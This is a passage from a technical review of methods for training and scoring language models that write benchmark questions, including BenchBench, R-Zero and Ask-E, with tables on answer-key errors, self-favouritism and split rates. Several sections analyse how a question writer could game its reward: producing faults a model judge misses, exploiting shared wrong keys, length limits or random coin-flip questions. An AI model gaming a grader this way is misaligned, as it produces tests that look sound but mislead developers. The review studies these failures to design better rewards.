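Two people checked a sample of items, but their results are inconclusive. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of 146 items, and they agreed on only one of the five. A similar check in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), which describes a system for generating benchmarks, found faults in six of 80 items. A model judge flagged five of the 80, including only three of the six that people had found. A judge with that accuracy can remove some faulty items but leaves many in the test. If a developer used its verdicts as a reward, the question writer could also learn to produce the kinds of fault the judge misses.

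### Writing skill and answering skill

Zheng and colleagues also compared how well models write tests with how well they answer them. They measured writing skill with an index that rises with discrimination and falls with the broken rate and the share of items with a negative correlation. The index had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with answering skill, and they conclude that writing tests is a separate skill from answering them.

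This figure also seems to be based on six models, since a rank correlation for seven or eight models without ties cannot round to 0.37. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about one time in four. The data are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench* reports a similar result from a contest in which each model had to invent a benchmark that was solvable but hard for leading models. Models could try again after seeing their failures, but only GPT-5.2 succeeded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong solvers, wrote tasks that were either too easy or impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a better writer than Opus 4.6, although it was a worse solver. The contest was small and its author calls it an early version, but the failures suggest that a model has to know roughly what other models can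 do to write a useful hard question, though not to answer one.

A writer also needs a correct answer key, which a program can supply if the writer can't. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models set each other questions about what a piece of code would output. The writer supplied the code and the wrong options, and a program ran the code to get the right answer. Questions from four weaker models were enough to separate two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the ranking changed little when the stronger models later added their own questions. With this method, a model can write questions that it could not answer itself. This helps with training, because a developer can start with a weaker writer and still get items that separate better models.

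### Adversarial items

About a quarter of the items in BenchBench were adversarial, meaning that the models were asked for trickier questions. Zheng and colleagues dropped 18.5% of these as faulty, compared with 8.1% of the standard items. One would expect the higher fault rate, given the errors in stumping questions written by people.

They then measured how much the accuracy of the panel's stronger models dropped from standard to adversarial items. The drop varied widely between writers and variants. In the Chinese theory-of-mind test, Qwen3-Next's adversarial items lowered accuracy by 62.1 percentage points, which Zheng and colleagues cite as an example of effective design.

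The drop in accuracy on adversarial items could equally be a sign of wrong answer keys. Even if the strong models had answered every standard item correctly, they would have scored only 38% on the adversarial ones. If they had scored 85% on the standard items, they would have scored 23% on the adversarial ones, about what random guessing gives on a question with four or five options. Strong models can fall for well-made traps that often, but many wrong keys would also produce scores this low. Qwen3-Next had the highest broken rate of the six writers, so wrong keys are worth checking for.

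Zheng and colleagues say that a drop in accuracy is informative only if the items are valid and still discriminate, but they report no separate discrimination figures for adversarial items. A reward for adversarial questions would need those figures because a faulty item can look like a hard one, as with the HLE screen.

### Agreement with established rankings

Zheng and colleagues also ranked the panel's models by their scores on each generated test and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched a reference ranking. In some variants, the rankings were similar whichever model wrote the test, while in others they depended heavily on the writer.

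Low agreement does not necessarily mean that a test is bad. Perlitz and colleagues studied more than 40 benchmarks and found that tau changes a lot with the choice of models. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, and agreement was lower among models of similar rank. Perlitz and colleagues recommend choosing at least ten models at random from the full range of quality and using the average of several benchmarks as the reference. BenchBench's panel just meets that minimum, but most of its models are mid-sized or small, and some may be too close in ability for any test to rank them reliably.

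High agreement with a reference ranking can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues took some reference rankings from the original benchmarks and others from the combined results of the generated tests. Agreement with the combined results shows that the generated tests resemble each other, but they could all share the same fault.

### Favouritism towards a writer's own family

A test may be easier for the model that wrote it and for related models, in which case it separates models partly by who made them. Zheng and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing each model family's accuracy on items written by its own members with its accuracy on items written by other models. They published detailed figures for computer science in English.

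The simple difference also depends on how hard the items are. If Claude writes harder questions than other models do, it will appear to do badly on its own items. A rough correction is to subtract the same difference for the whole panel, which is its average pass rate on that family's items minus its average on other families' items.

| Family | Own items minus others' items, in points | After correcting for difficulty |
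|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grok | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −6.1 |

After the correction, seven of the eight families are within about a point of zero, which chance could easily explain. Claude still did worse on its own items, but it answered only 243 of them. This variant therefore shows no general tendency for models to do better on their family's items. The correction is approximate, because the panel's pass rates leave out items graded by a model.

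Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, handled difficulty more carefully. They built a benchmark of 1,800 code-completion tasks, about a third each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and tested nine newer models on it. They then fitted a logistic regression to every pass or fail:

log-odds of passing = model + writer's family + language + category + length + δ × same family

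The first term controls for the ability of the model being tested, and the second for the difficulty of the tasks each family wrote. The next three control for the programming language, the type of task and the length of the completion. "Same family" is 1 if the writer and the test taker come from the same provider and 0 otherwise, so δ is the same-family advantage that remains after controlling for the other terms.

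Kumarappan and colleagues found that δ was small and not statistically significant. Rankings based on each writer's tasks alone also agreed closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91. A developer can use the same regression on any response matrix that includes several families as both writers and test takers.

Other researchers have found that model-written tests clearly favour the model that wrote them. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and divided each model's accuracy by the average of all seven. Models had higher relative accuracy on their own tests than on human-made benchmarks, by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding.

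To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time. They had a model reword human questions, write its own questions, or write the answer key for human questions. The answer key mattered most, accounting for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that gets an answer wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and the key then marks that mistake as correct. Broken items can therefore systematically favour the model that wrote them, as well as add noise.

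A model that writes a test can favor itself more when it also judges the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. When each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations into English, it ranked itself first. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12, while the other two gave it 1.67. The bias was much smaller, but still present, when an independent program scored the translations. The effect may be weaker elsewhere, since Xu and colleagues chose these languages partly because the models all translated more common ones too well to be told apart.

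These findings help explain why Kumarappan and colleagues found no favouritism. They checked answers by running code instead of using a model judge, and they required reference solutions to pass automatic tests, which removes many wrong keys. People also reviewed every task, and the writers were older than the models tested. BenchBench is less well protected against favouritism because most of its keys come from the writer, and its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is related to one of the writers and two of the panel members.

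A question writer in training could learn to exploit this kind of favouritism if models from its own family are on the panel. Gould and colleagues told each model to write questions that it could answer and its opponents could not. Most models did best on their own questions, but only after the researchers had removed questions the writer usually got wrong, which gives every writer an advantage on the rest. A simple precaution is to leave the writer's family out of the panel whose answers determine the reward.

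### Discrimination measured within the test

BenchBench calculates an item's discrimination by correlating models' scores on that item with their scores on the rest of the same writer's test. With ten models, the estimate for a single item is very rough. A larger panel would not solve the more basic problem, which is that the writer also controls what the item is compared with.

Suppose a writer produces ten items. Half of the panel knows all the right answers, and the other half shares the writer's misconceptions and gives the same wrong answers the writer would.

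| Wrong keys out of ten | Average point-biserial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

If all ten keys are wrong, every item agrees perfectly with the rest of the test, and the test ranks the panel backwards. If the writer corrected two of those keys, the average agreement would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, because the two correct items would disagree with the other eight. Reinforcement learning that rewarded this average would discourage the correction. Real tests are unlikely to be this extreme, but the same problem can occur on a smaller scale when a writer makes related mistakes throughout one topic.

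Comparing new items with a separate set of expert-checked questions would also avoid this problem. For BenchBench, the original benchmarks could supply that set, but a new item could still get a low score if it measures something useful that they do not cover.

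## R-Zero: rewarding questions the solver is unsure about

Zheng and colleagues compared question writers without training them, whereas *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one, called the challenger. The challenger writes mathematics problems for a second model, the solver, and gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers to a problem agree. The problems are meant as training material for the solver, not as a test. A developer might still want to use the reward for test items, because it requires no human answer keys and only one model to answer the questions.

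### How the loop works

The challenger and the solver start as copies of the same base model and take turns training. In the challenger's turn, the solver stays fixed and answers each new question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the key. If p is the share of answers that match the key, then

reward = min(p, 1 − p)

This reward is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when all ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues use twice this value, 1 − 2|p − ½|, and then subtract a penalty for repetition.

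Without the penalty, the challenger could keep writing the same half-solved question. A program compares the wording of the questions in a batch, groups similar ones, and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of one another, each of the 32 loses 0.25. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out two gaps in this rule. The challenger can repeat an old question in a later batch or reuse the same reasoning in different words.

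Next, the challenger writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each ten times. Huang and colleagues keep the questions on which three to seven answers match the majority answer. The solver trains on these, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other. The next round starts with the improved solver.

The 50% target suits the training method, which compares the solver's answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average. If every answer gets the same score, the solver has nothing to learn from the comparison.

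### Gains in mathematics

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The middle column gives the solver's scores after it trained on questions from a challenger that had received no training.

| Base model | Before training | Untrained challenger | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
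| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The challenger's reward made a large difference for Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-8B made about two thirds of its gain without it. The abstract gives a gain of 6.5 points for Qwen3-4B instead of 7.4, which matches a slightly lower final score elsewhere in the paper. Removing the repetition penalty lowered that final score by 3.3 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 1.7.

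The improvement did not last. Qwen3-4B got worse in the fourth round, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after the first. In *D2Evo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero and saw no improvement after the first round, even in the larger models. Their Qwen3-8B went from 47.2 to 51.9, then slipped to 51.3 and 50.4.

### Majority answers as keys

Huang and colleagues checked the majority-vote answer keys against GPT-4o's answers and, in a separate analysis, against Gemini's. They also tried using a single model as both challenger and solver.

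| Round | Keys correct according to GPT-4o | Keys correct according to Gemini | One model in both roles, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 33% |
| 4 | not measured | 42% | 34% |

GPT-4o and Gemini can make mistakes too, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both checks show a steep fall over the first three rounds. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the questions getting harder, which makes the solver's majority answer less reliable.

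The reward also favours questions whose answer keys are unstable. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of a wrong majority key. The solver may usually give the right answer but happen to give the wrong one more often in a small sample, or the wrong answer may be its most common one overall.

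| Solver's chance of giving the right answer | Key correct with 11 answers | Key correct with 101 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Sampling more answers from the solver helps when the majority answer was wrong by chance, but it makes a wrong answer key more likely when the solver is usually wrong. We cannot tell which case applies from the solver's answers alone. The challenger's reward is highest when about 50% of the solver's answers match the majority answer, and at that level the majority can easily change from one set of answers to the next.

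Strong agreement does not guarantee a correct key either. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) describes a system for questions about videos, in which a program works out the correct answers. Majority voting would have given the wrong key for 52.5% of 7,420 sets of eight answers. In 14.8% of the sets, all eight answers agreed on a wrong option.

Training can then entrench the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a solver rewarded for matching a wrong answer key gives that answer more often, so the wrong answer wins the next majority vote by a wider margin.

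Wrong answer keys do not fully explain why R-Zero stops working. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its keys were correct, while Qwen3-4B was still improving with 49% correct. Training can evidently work despite many wrong keys, but in a test they would cap even a perfect model's score, as they do in HLE.

### What the reward would do in a test

Even with perfect answer keys, one solver's uncertainty doesn't measure differences between models. In the two-parameter model, the reward pushes the difficulty, b, towards the solver's ability but does not reward higher discrimination, a. Suppose a solver has an ability of 0, a stronger model has an ability of 1, and each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. If the solver answered each question many times, the rewards would be as follows.

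| Question | Solver's chance of passing | Stronger model's chance of passing | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, a = 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Shallow, a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Uninformative, a = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Reversed, a = −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Solver always makes the same mistake, stronger model never does | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first four questions earn the maximum reward, although only the first separates the models well in the right direction. The last question separates them perfectly but earns nothing, because the solver's answers all agree. A challenger trained this way would learn to avoid such questions.

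Uninformative questions are also easy to write. Asking models to pick one of two numbers at random could split the answers of weak and strong models alike. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that a writer rewarded for hitting a target success rate can earn the top reward with questions that solvers pass at that rate whatever their ability. It recommends basing questions on varied real data and keeping the writer close to its original behaviour.

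Huang and colleagues gave 200 questions from each round to four versions of the solver, though they did not set out to measure discrimination. In the scores below, GPT-4o's answers count as correct.

| Questions from | Base model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 13.0 |
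| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 2.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 6.5 |

The challenger in each round targeted the solver from the previous round. Those solvers scored 48%, 53% and 45%, so the difficulty was about right each time. Yet the second set could not distinguish the base model from the trained solvers, which were about six points better on the mathematics benchmarks. The first set did distinguish them, perhaps partly because the trained solvers had practised on questions from the same challenger. This is a weak test, because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but it gives no sign that the reward improves discrimination.

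### Disagreement between three solvers

One possible remedy is to use several solvers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) added a reward for disagreement between three solvers. The first is a Qwen3-4B model after one round of R-Zero. The second is the same model at a higher temperature, which makes its answers more random. The third is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each solver answers a question ten times, and its most common answer counts as its vote.

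The disagreement reward is the entropy of the three votes, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

disagreement = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …) / ln 3

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of votes for each answer. A two-to-one split has shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.637 / 1.099 = 0.58. The challenger's full reward is min(p, 1 − p), calculated from all 30 answers, plus half the disagreement, minus the repetition penalty. The last column below leaves out the penalty and assumes each solver gives the same answer all ten times.

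| Votes | Disagreement | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.83 |

A two-to-one split gets the same reward whether the two solvers that agree are right, the third is right, or all three are wrong. The reward also doesn't depend on which solvers disagree. A split between the two Qwen solvers reflects their different temperatures, not a difference between models.

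The top reward goes to a question that gets three different answers, at most one of which can be right. An ambiguous question can easily produce this pattern. If a problem leaves out a necessary number, for example, each solver may assume a different one. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers sampled ten answers to each question and then clarified the wording. The model's uncertainty fell most on the ambiguous questions, by 37% to 67% in three of the reported tests, so unclear wording must have caused much of the disagreement.

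We can use the published averages and standard deviations to estimate roughly how the challenger's questions changed during training, assuming all three solvers responded each time.

| Votes | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 18% | 7% |
| Two to one | 51% | 51% |
| All different | 31% | 42% |

The challenger shifted from questions on which the solvers agreed to questions on which all three gave different answers. These may be harder, more ambiguous or both. Selvendran and Zhang do not report how many were ambiguous or had wrong keys. To identify ambiguous questions, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) suggests generating the plausible readings of a question directly rather than inferring ambiguity from answers, because answers also depend on what the model knows.

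A new solver trained on these questions scored slightly higher on competition mathematics than one from the first round of ordinary R-Zero.

| Benchmark | R-Zero | With the disagreement reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.20 | 60.40 | +1.20 |
| AMC | 44.38 | 45.70 | +1.32 |
| Olympiad | 29.48 | 30.96 | +1.48 |
| Average of these three | 44.35 | 45.69 | +1.34 |
| GSM8K | 89.99 | 89.39 | −0.60 |

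Selvendran and Zhang attribute the loss on GSM8K to having fewer routine problems in the training set. All these changes are small. With 500 problems, each MATH-500 score has a standard error of about two points. The comparison may also favour the new reward, because it was used in an extra round of training after the baseline. Selvendran and Zhang ran only one round with it, so they could not tell whether it prevents the later decline.

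### Real questions and separate quality scores

Other researchers have tried to keep the questions sound instead of changing how the reward measures uncertainty. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a similar loop with programming problems and found that a strict filter on the questions entering training prevented collapse. None of the rewards in the study prevented collapse without the filter.

In D2Evo, Zhang and colleagues give the question writer a real problem that is moderately hard for the current solver, along with its solution, and ask it to write a new problem. The solver's majority answer is still the answer key, but GPT-5.2 checks it before the question is used for training.

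Over three rounds with Qwen3-4B, the share of majority-vote answer keys that matched GPT-5.2's answers rose from 64.5% to 76.5%, even though the questions became harder. Zhang and colleagues used the final solver to answer the questions from every round, so the improvement came from the questions and not from a better solver. The model averaged 51.4 in mathematics, compared with 46.9 in their rerun of R-Zero and 49.2 with real problems of random difficulty. Matching the difficulty therefore helped, but the method still depends on a stronger model to check the keys.

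*CasePlay* (2026) describes a system that writes medical questions from published case reports. The writer takes the correct answer from the report, and the solver answers without seeing it. The writer is still rewarded for questions the solver gets right 50% of the time, but the solver also scores each question on whether it combines several clues, requires deep reasoning and has plausible wrong options.

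The researchers first took an earlier method's questions and looked at those the solver had answered correctly exactly half the time. Of these, 31.3% had a quality score of 0.6 or less. Training on the better ones raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.1% to 64.3%, while training on a random selection raised it to 63.5%. In the full system, accuracy was 66.2% with the quality scores and 64.3% without them. R-Zero, which did not use the case reports, ended at 62.4%, below the starting model.

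These results support scoring quality separately from difficulty, but the quality scores are still a model's judgments. They correlated at 0.71 with scores from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The correlation was lowest, at 0.63, for the quality of the wrong options, and wrong options were a likely cause of the reversed items in the Singapore exam study.

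## Ask-E: rewarding questions that exactly one of two models can solve

*Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question writer for telling two models apart, which it does by writing a question that exactly one of them solves. R-Zero instead rewards one solver's uncertainty, which does not compare that solver with any other model. Pratt and colleagues call a question that only one model solves "calibrated", but "split question" avoids confusion with item calibration. Ask-E is both a benchmark for question writers and an environment for training them, and so far all its questions are mathematical.

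### A session, step by step

The writer faces two solvers, which it knows only as Model 1 and Model 2. In the benchmark, it first has four probing rounds. In each round, it asks a question, both solvers answer, and it sees their final answers with a short summary of how they reached them. The solvers do not remember earlier questions. The writer then produces a final question, which may be one it asked while probing.

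Each solver answers the final question once. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers it three times to supply the answer key. If its three answers disagree, the session counts as a failure. Otherwise, the writer succeeds if exactly one solver matches the key.

In one published session, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the writer, and the solvers were Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-27B.

| Round | Question | Key | Ministral | Qwen |
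|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | Remainder when 2023^2023 is divided by 100 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Probe 2 | Tenth term of a sequence in which each term depends on the previous two | 4181 | 4181 | 4181 |
| Probe 3 | Number of 8-letter strings of A, B and C that do not contain "AB" | 2584 | 1393 | 2584 |
| Probe 4 | Expected number of die rolls to get two sixes in a row | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Final | Number of 6-letter strings of A, B, C and D that do not contain "AB" | 2911 | 2397 | 2911 |

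To solve the final question, let S(n) be the number of valid strings of length n. Adding any of the four letters to a valid string of length n − 1 gives 4S(n − 1) strings. Some of these now end in "AB", and there is one for each valid string of length n − 2, because "AB" can follow any of them. Therefore

S(n) = 4S(n − 1) − S(n − 2)

Starting from S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 4, this gives 15, 56, 209, 780 and finally 2911.

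Gemini concluded from the third probe that Ministral has trouble setting up this kind of count, so it reused the question with a different alphabet and length. The strategy worked, but it relied on a single failure and found only a narrow weakness, since Ministral had answered the other three probes correctly. A writer could also find split questions this way by repeating whatever one solver had just failed, without identifying the cause.

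### Benchmark results

The benchmark has 20 solvers. Seventeen are open-weight models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three are Google's Gemini Flash models. The 20 solvers form 190 pairs, and each writer has ten sessions with every pair, or 1,900 sessions per writer.

| Question writer | Sessions that ended in a split |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
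| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

The weaker writers failed mostly because their questions were too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, and worst when both were strong. Since developers usually have the most need to tell the strongest models apart, its overall rate overstates how useful its questions would be.

Pratt and colleagues argue that a model needs more skill to consistently write questions that exactly one of two models can solve than to answer them. The writers' results only partly followed their general ability, since Flash Lite did worse than a model with 4 billion parameters. However, the Gemini writers used low reasoning effort, while DeepSeek used high effort.

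Other contests between question writers give mixed evidence on whether the best solvers also write the best questions. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models set each other programming puzzles, and the rank correlation between writing and solving was 0.81. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write mathematics problems for each other. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. MathDuels scores writers on how hard their problems are, so its best writer is not necessarily the best at writing problems that only one of two models can solve.

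### How much probing helps

To measure the value of probing, Pratt and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions without contact with the solvers, then tested each question on all 190 pairs. Exactly one solver was right in only 16.3% of the results, and both were right in 81.7%. They conclude that most of the performance comes from probing and fitting questions to the pair.

This comparison probably exaggerates the need to fit each pair. If k of the 20 solvers pass a question, the question splits k(20 − k) pairs.

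| Solvers that pass | Pairs split | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 19% |
| 15 | 75 | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 53% |

The 50 questions performed about as they would if 18 of the 20 solvers passed each one. A single question that half the solvers pass would split 53% of the pairs if it were asked in every session without probing, more than Gemini's 44.9%. Much of the benefit of probing could therefore come from learning that these solvers need harder questions. A better baseline would tell the writer this without letting it probe the pair.

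Gemini did vary the difficulty of its questions to suit the target models, though. Pratt and colleagues had each writer produce questions for a pair of small models and for a pair of Gemini Flash models, then gave both sets to Qwen3.5-2B. When the questions came from the strongest writers, it failed substantially more of those meant for the Flash models than of those meant for the small models. With the weaker writers, there was little or no difference.

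Henniger and Poesia found a smaller effect from experience with an opponent. In a 14-round duel, their writers could see the results of all earlier rounds. The puzzles slowly got harder, as measured by the success rates of three outside models, which fell by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points per round.

### How reliable the key is

As with R-Zero's majority votes, matching answers do not guarantee a correct answer key. If a question has two plausible readings and the model always chooses the first, a solver that chooses the second will be marked wrong. The session then counts as a split even if both solvers reason perfectly.

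Pratt and colleagues accept some of this noise. They treat the third model's answers as part of the pattern the writer has to produce, rather than as a check on the writer's own solution. This is a reasonable way to score how well a writer predicts models' answers, but a developer who wants to reuse the questions in a test needs correct answer keys.

When Claude Opus 5 supplied the keys instead, no writer's split rate changed by more than 0.6 points. Pratt and colleagues also reported almost the same rate for Gemini, 45.1%, in an earlier draft that used a single answer as the key. So the benchmark's totals do not depend much on where the key comes from. Individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out, and two strong models can misread a question in the same way.

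### Training a question writer

Pratt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B as a question writer. It had three rounds to probe each pair of models, drawn from a pool of 12 solvers. None of the solvers was better than the question writer at mathematics, so it could not learn by copying a stronger model. The main part of the reward depended on the final question.

| Result | Reward |
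|---|---|
| Exactly one solver is right | +1.0 |
| Both are right (too easy) | +0.2 |
| Neither is right (too hard) | −0.2 |

They found that rewarding easy questions more than hard ones helped, possibly because unclear questions tend to end up in the "too hard" group. They also applied a penalty of 0.05 for each turn in the wrong format.

A diversity bonus discouraged repetition. A small model turned each question into an embedding and compared it with the five most similar of the last 5,000 questions. The bonus was one minus the average similarity, so a question unlike any recent one earned the most. Pratt and colleagues multiplied the bonus by the main reward, or by zero if that reward was negative, to stop the writer from collecting it with novel nonsense. They say the bonus applies only to questions that exactly one solver passes, but the formula, taken literally, would also give a fifth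 of the bonus to questions that both pass.

The scoring was looser than in the benchmark because the key was a single answer from the writer itself, with no filter for questions with unstable answers. The writer also began as a copy of one of the 12 solvers, and that solver appears in 11 of the 66 possible pairs. If the writer makes a mistake that this solver shares and the other solver avoids, the wrong answer becomes the key and the question earns the full reward. Yuan and colleagues found that shared mistakes of this kind are the main reason models do better on tests they wrote themselves.

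The question writer could also exploit length limits. A solver that runs out of space before its final answer usually counts as wrong. Pratt and colleagues consider this acceptable because unsure models tend to keep repeating flawed reasoning. But a question that needs a long calculation could separate two models that can both solve it, if one is too wordy to finish within the limit.

The split rate rose over 200 training steps in all three runs. The trained writer also became slightly better at answering questions, although it received no reward for correct answers. The table shows the average share of correct answers over eight attempts at each problem and the share of problems solved at least once.

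| Test | Problems | Average, before | Average, after | Solved at least once, before | Solved at least once, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% | 70.3% | 71.3% |

Across all 550 problems, the average gain was 1.1 points, and the three runs gained between 0.7 and 1.4. Pratt and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the gain is real. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared all three runs with the same baseline scores, so if the original model scored low by chance, every run would appear to have improved. The results suggest a small benefit but do not show whether the questions became better test items.

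### Splits in either direction

Ask-E gives the same reward whichever of the two solvers is right. Pratt and colleagues chose this rule because rewarding a question only when the stronger solver succeeds and the weaker one fails would require a trusted ranking of the solvers, which they want to avoid. They also point out that a model that is stronger overall can still fail a question that a weaker one solves.

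In 75 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 split questions (8.8%), the weaker solver was right and the stronger one was wrong. The weaker solver is the one with fewer correct answers over the pair's ten final questions. In pairs where one solver had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the other more than 8 billion, the weaker solver was right in 9 of 288 splits (3.1%).

These figures are encouraging, but the definition of the "weaker" solver makes them look better than they are. Questions that both solvers pass or both fail don't change the gap between their totals, so the solver with fewer correct answers is the one that won fewer splits, and it can never win more than half. If a pair had five splits and each was a coin toss, the weaker solver would win 31% of them on average, not 50%.

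The observed 8.8% is well below that, so most splits probably reflect a consistent difference between the solvers. But the check cannot detect a pair in which the writer's questions consistently favour the model that is weaker by other measures. An independent ranking, such as one from an established mathematics test, would fix this. Even a ranking based on the solvers' results in their other pairs would be better than using the same ten questions twice.

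### How much of the split rate is luck

Gemini was not trained on this reward, so its results do not show what reinforcement learning would favour. To work that out, suppose the two solvers pass a question with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their answers are independent. The question splits them if the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse:

split rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Rearranging this separates luck from the difference between the solvers:

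split rate = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two terms are the variances of each solver's own results, and they are largest when each solver passes half the time. Only the last term measures the difference between the solvers.

| p₁ | p₂ | Split rate | Part due to luck | Part due to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
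| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

If two solvers each pass a question half the time, exactly one of them passes it 50% of the time, even if the solvers are identical. This happens less often when the pass rates are 0.95 and 0.65, although there is a real gap of 30 points between the solvers on that question. It happens 82% of the time when the pass rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and equally often for the question in the last row, where those rates are reversed.

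The rewards for easy and hard questions barely change this, adding only 0.2 × (p₁ + p₂ − 1) to the expected reward. For two identical solvers, the total peaks at 0.52, when the pass rate is 0.6. A writer can therefore earn about half of the maximum main reward without separating the solvers. The reward is still higher for questions that clearly separate them, so training favours those questions, but only if the writer can find them. When the solvers are both strong and similar, such questions are rare, and questions that both solve erratically may be the easiest source of reward.

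Pratt and colleagues recognise that a writer could ask models to flip a coin, and rely on the three-answer check to reject such questions. If the answers were truly random, the check would still accept one in four of these questions, because three coin tosses match that often. It also accepts questions that the cross-check model solves reliably but both solvers get right only half the time. Training uses a single key answer, so it has no such check. Pratt and colleagues saw no sign of this kind of cheating in practice.

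### Signed rewards and repeated attempts

A signed reward is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the stronger solver answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is the same for the weaker solver. The reward is positive when only the stronger solver is right and negative when only the weaker one is. Its average is p₁ − p₂, the difference between the solvers' probabilities of being right. This is zero for identical solvers and negative for questions that the weaker solver is more likely to get right.

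Repeated attempts make each estimate more precise but don't show which solver should win. They can also remove the reward for luck without ranking the solvers. If both solvers answer twice, we can calculate x₁ − x₂ for each attempt and multiply the two results. The product is 1 if the same solver wins both times, −1 if each wins once, and 0 otherwise, and its average is (p₁ − p₂)². The table compares the average rewards when solver 1 is the stronger model.

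| Reward | Answers per solver | Pass rates 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any split | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Size of the gap in observed pass rates | 10 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product of two attempts | 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Signed | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

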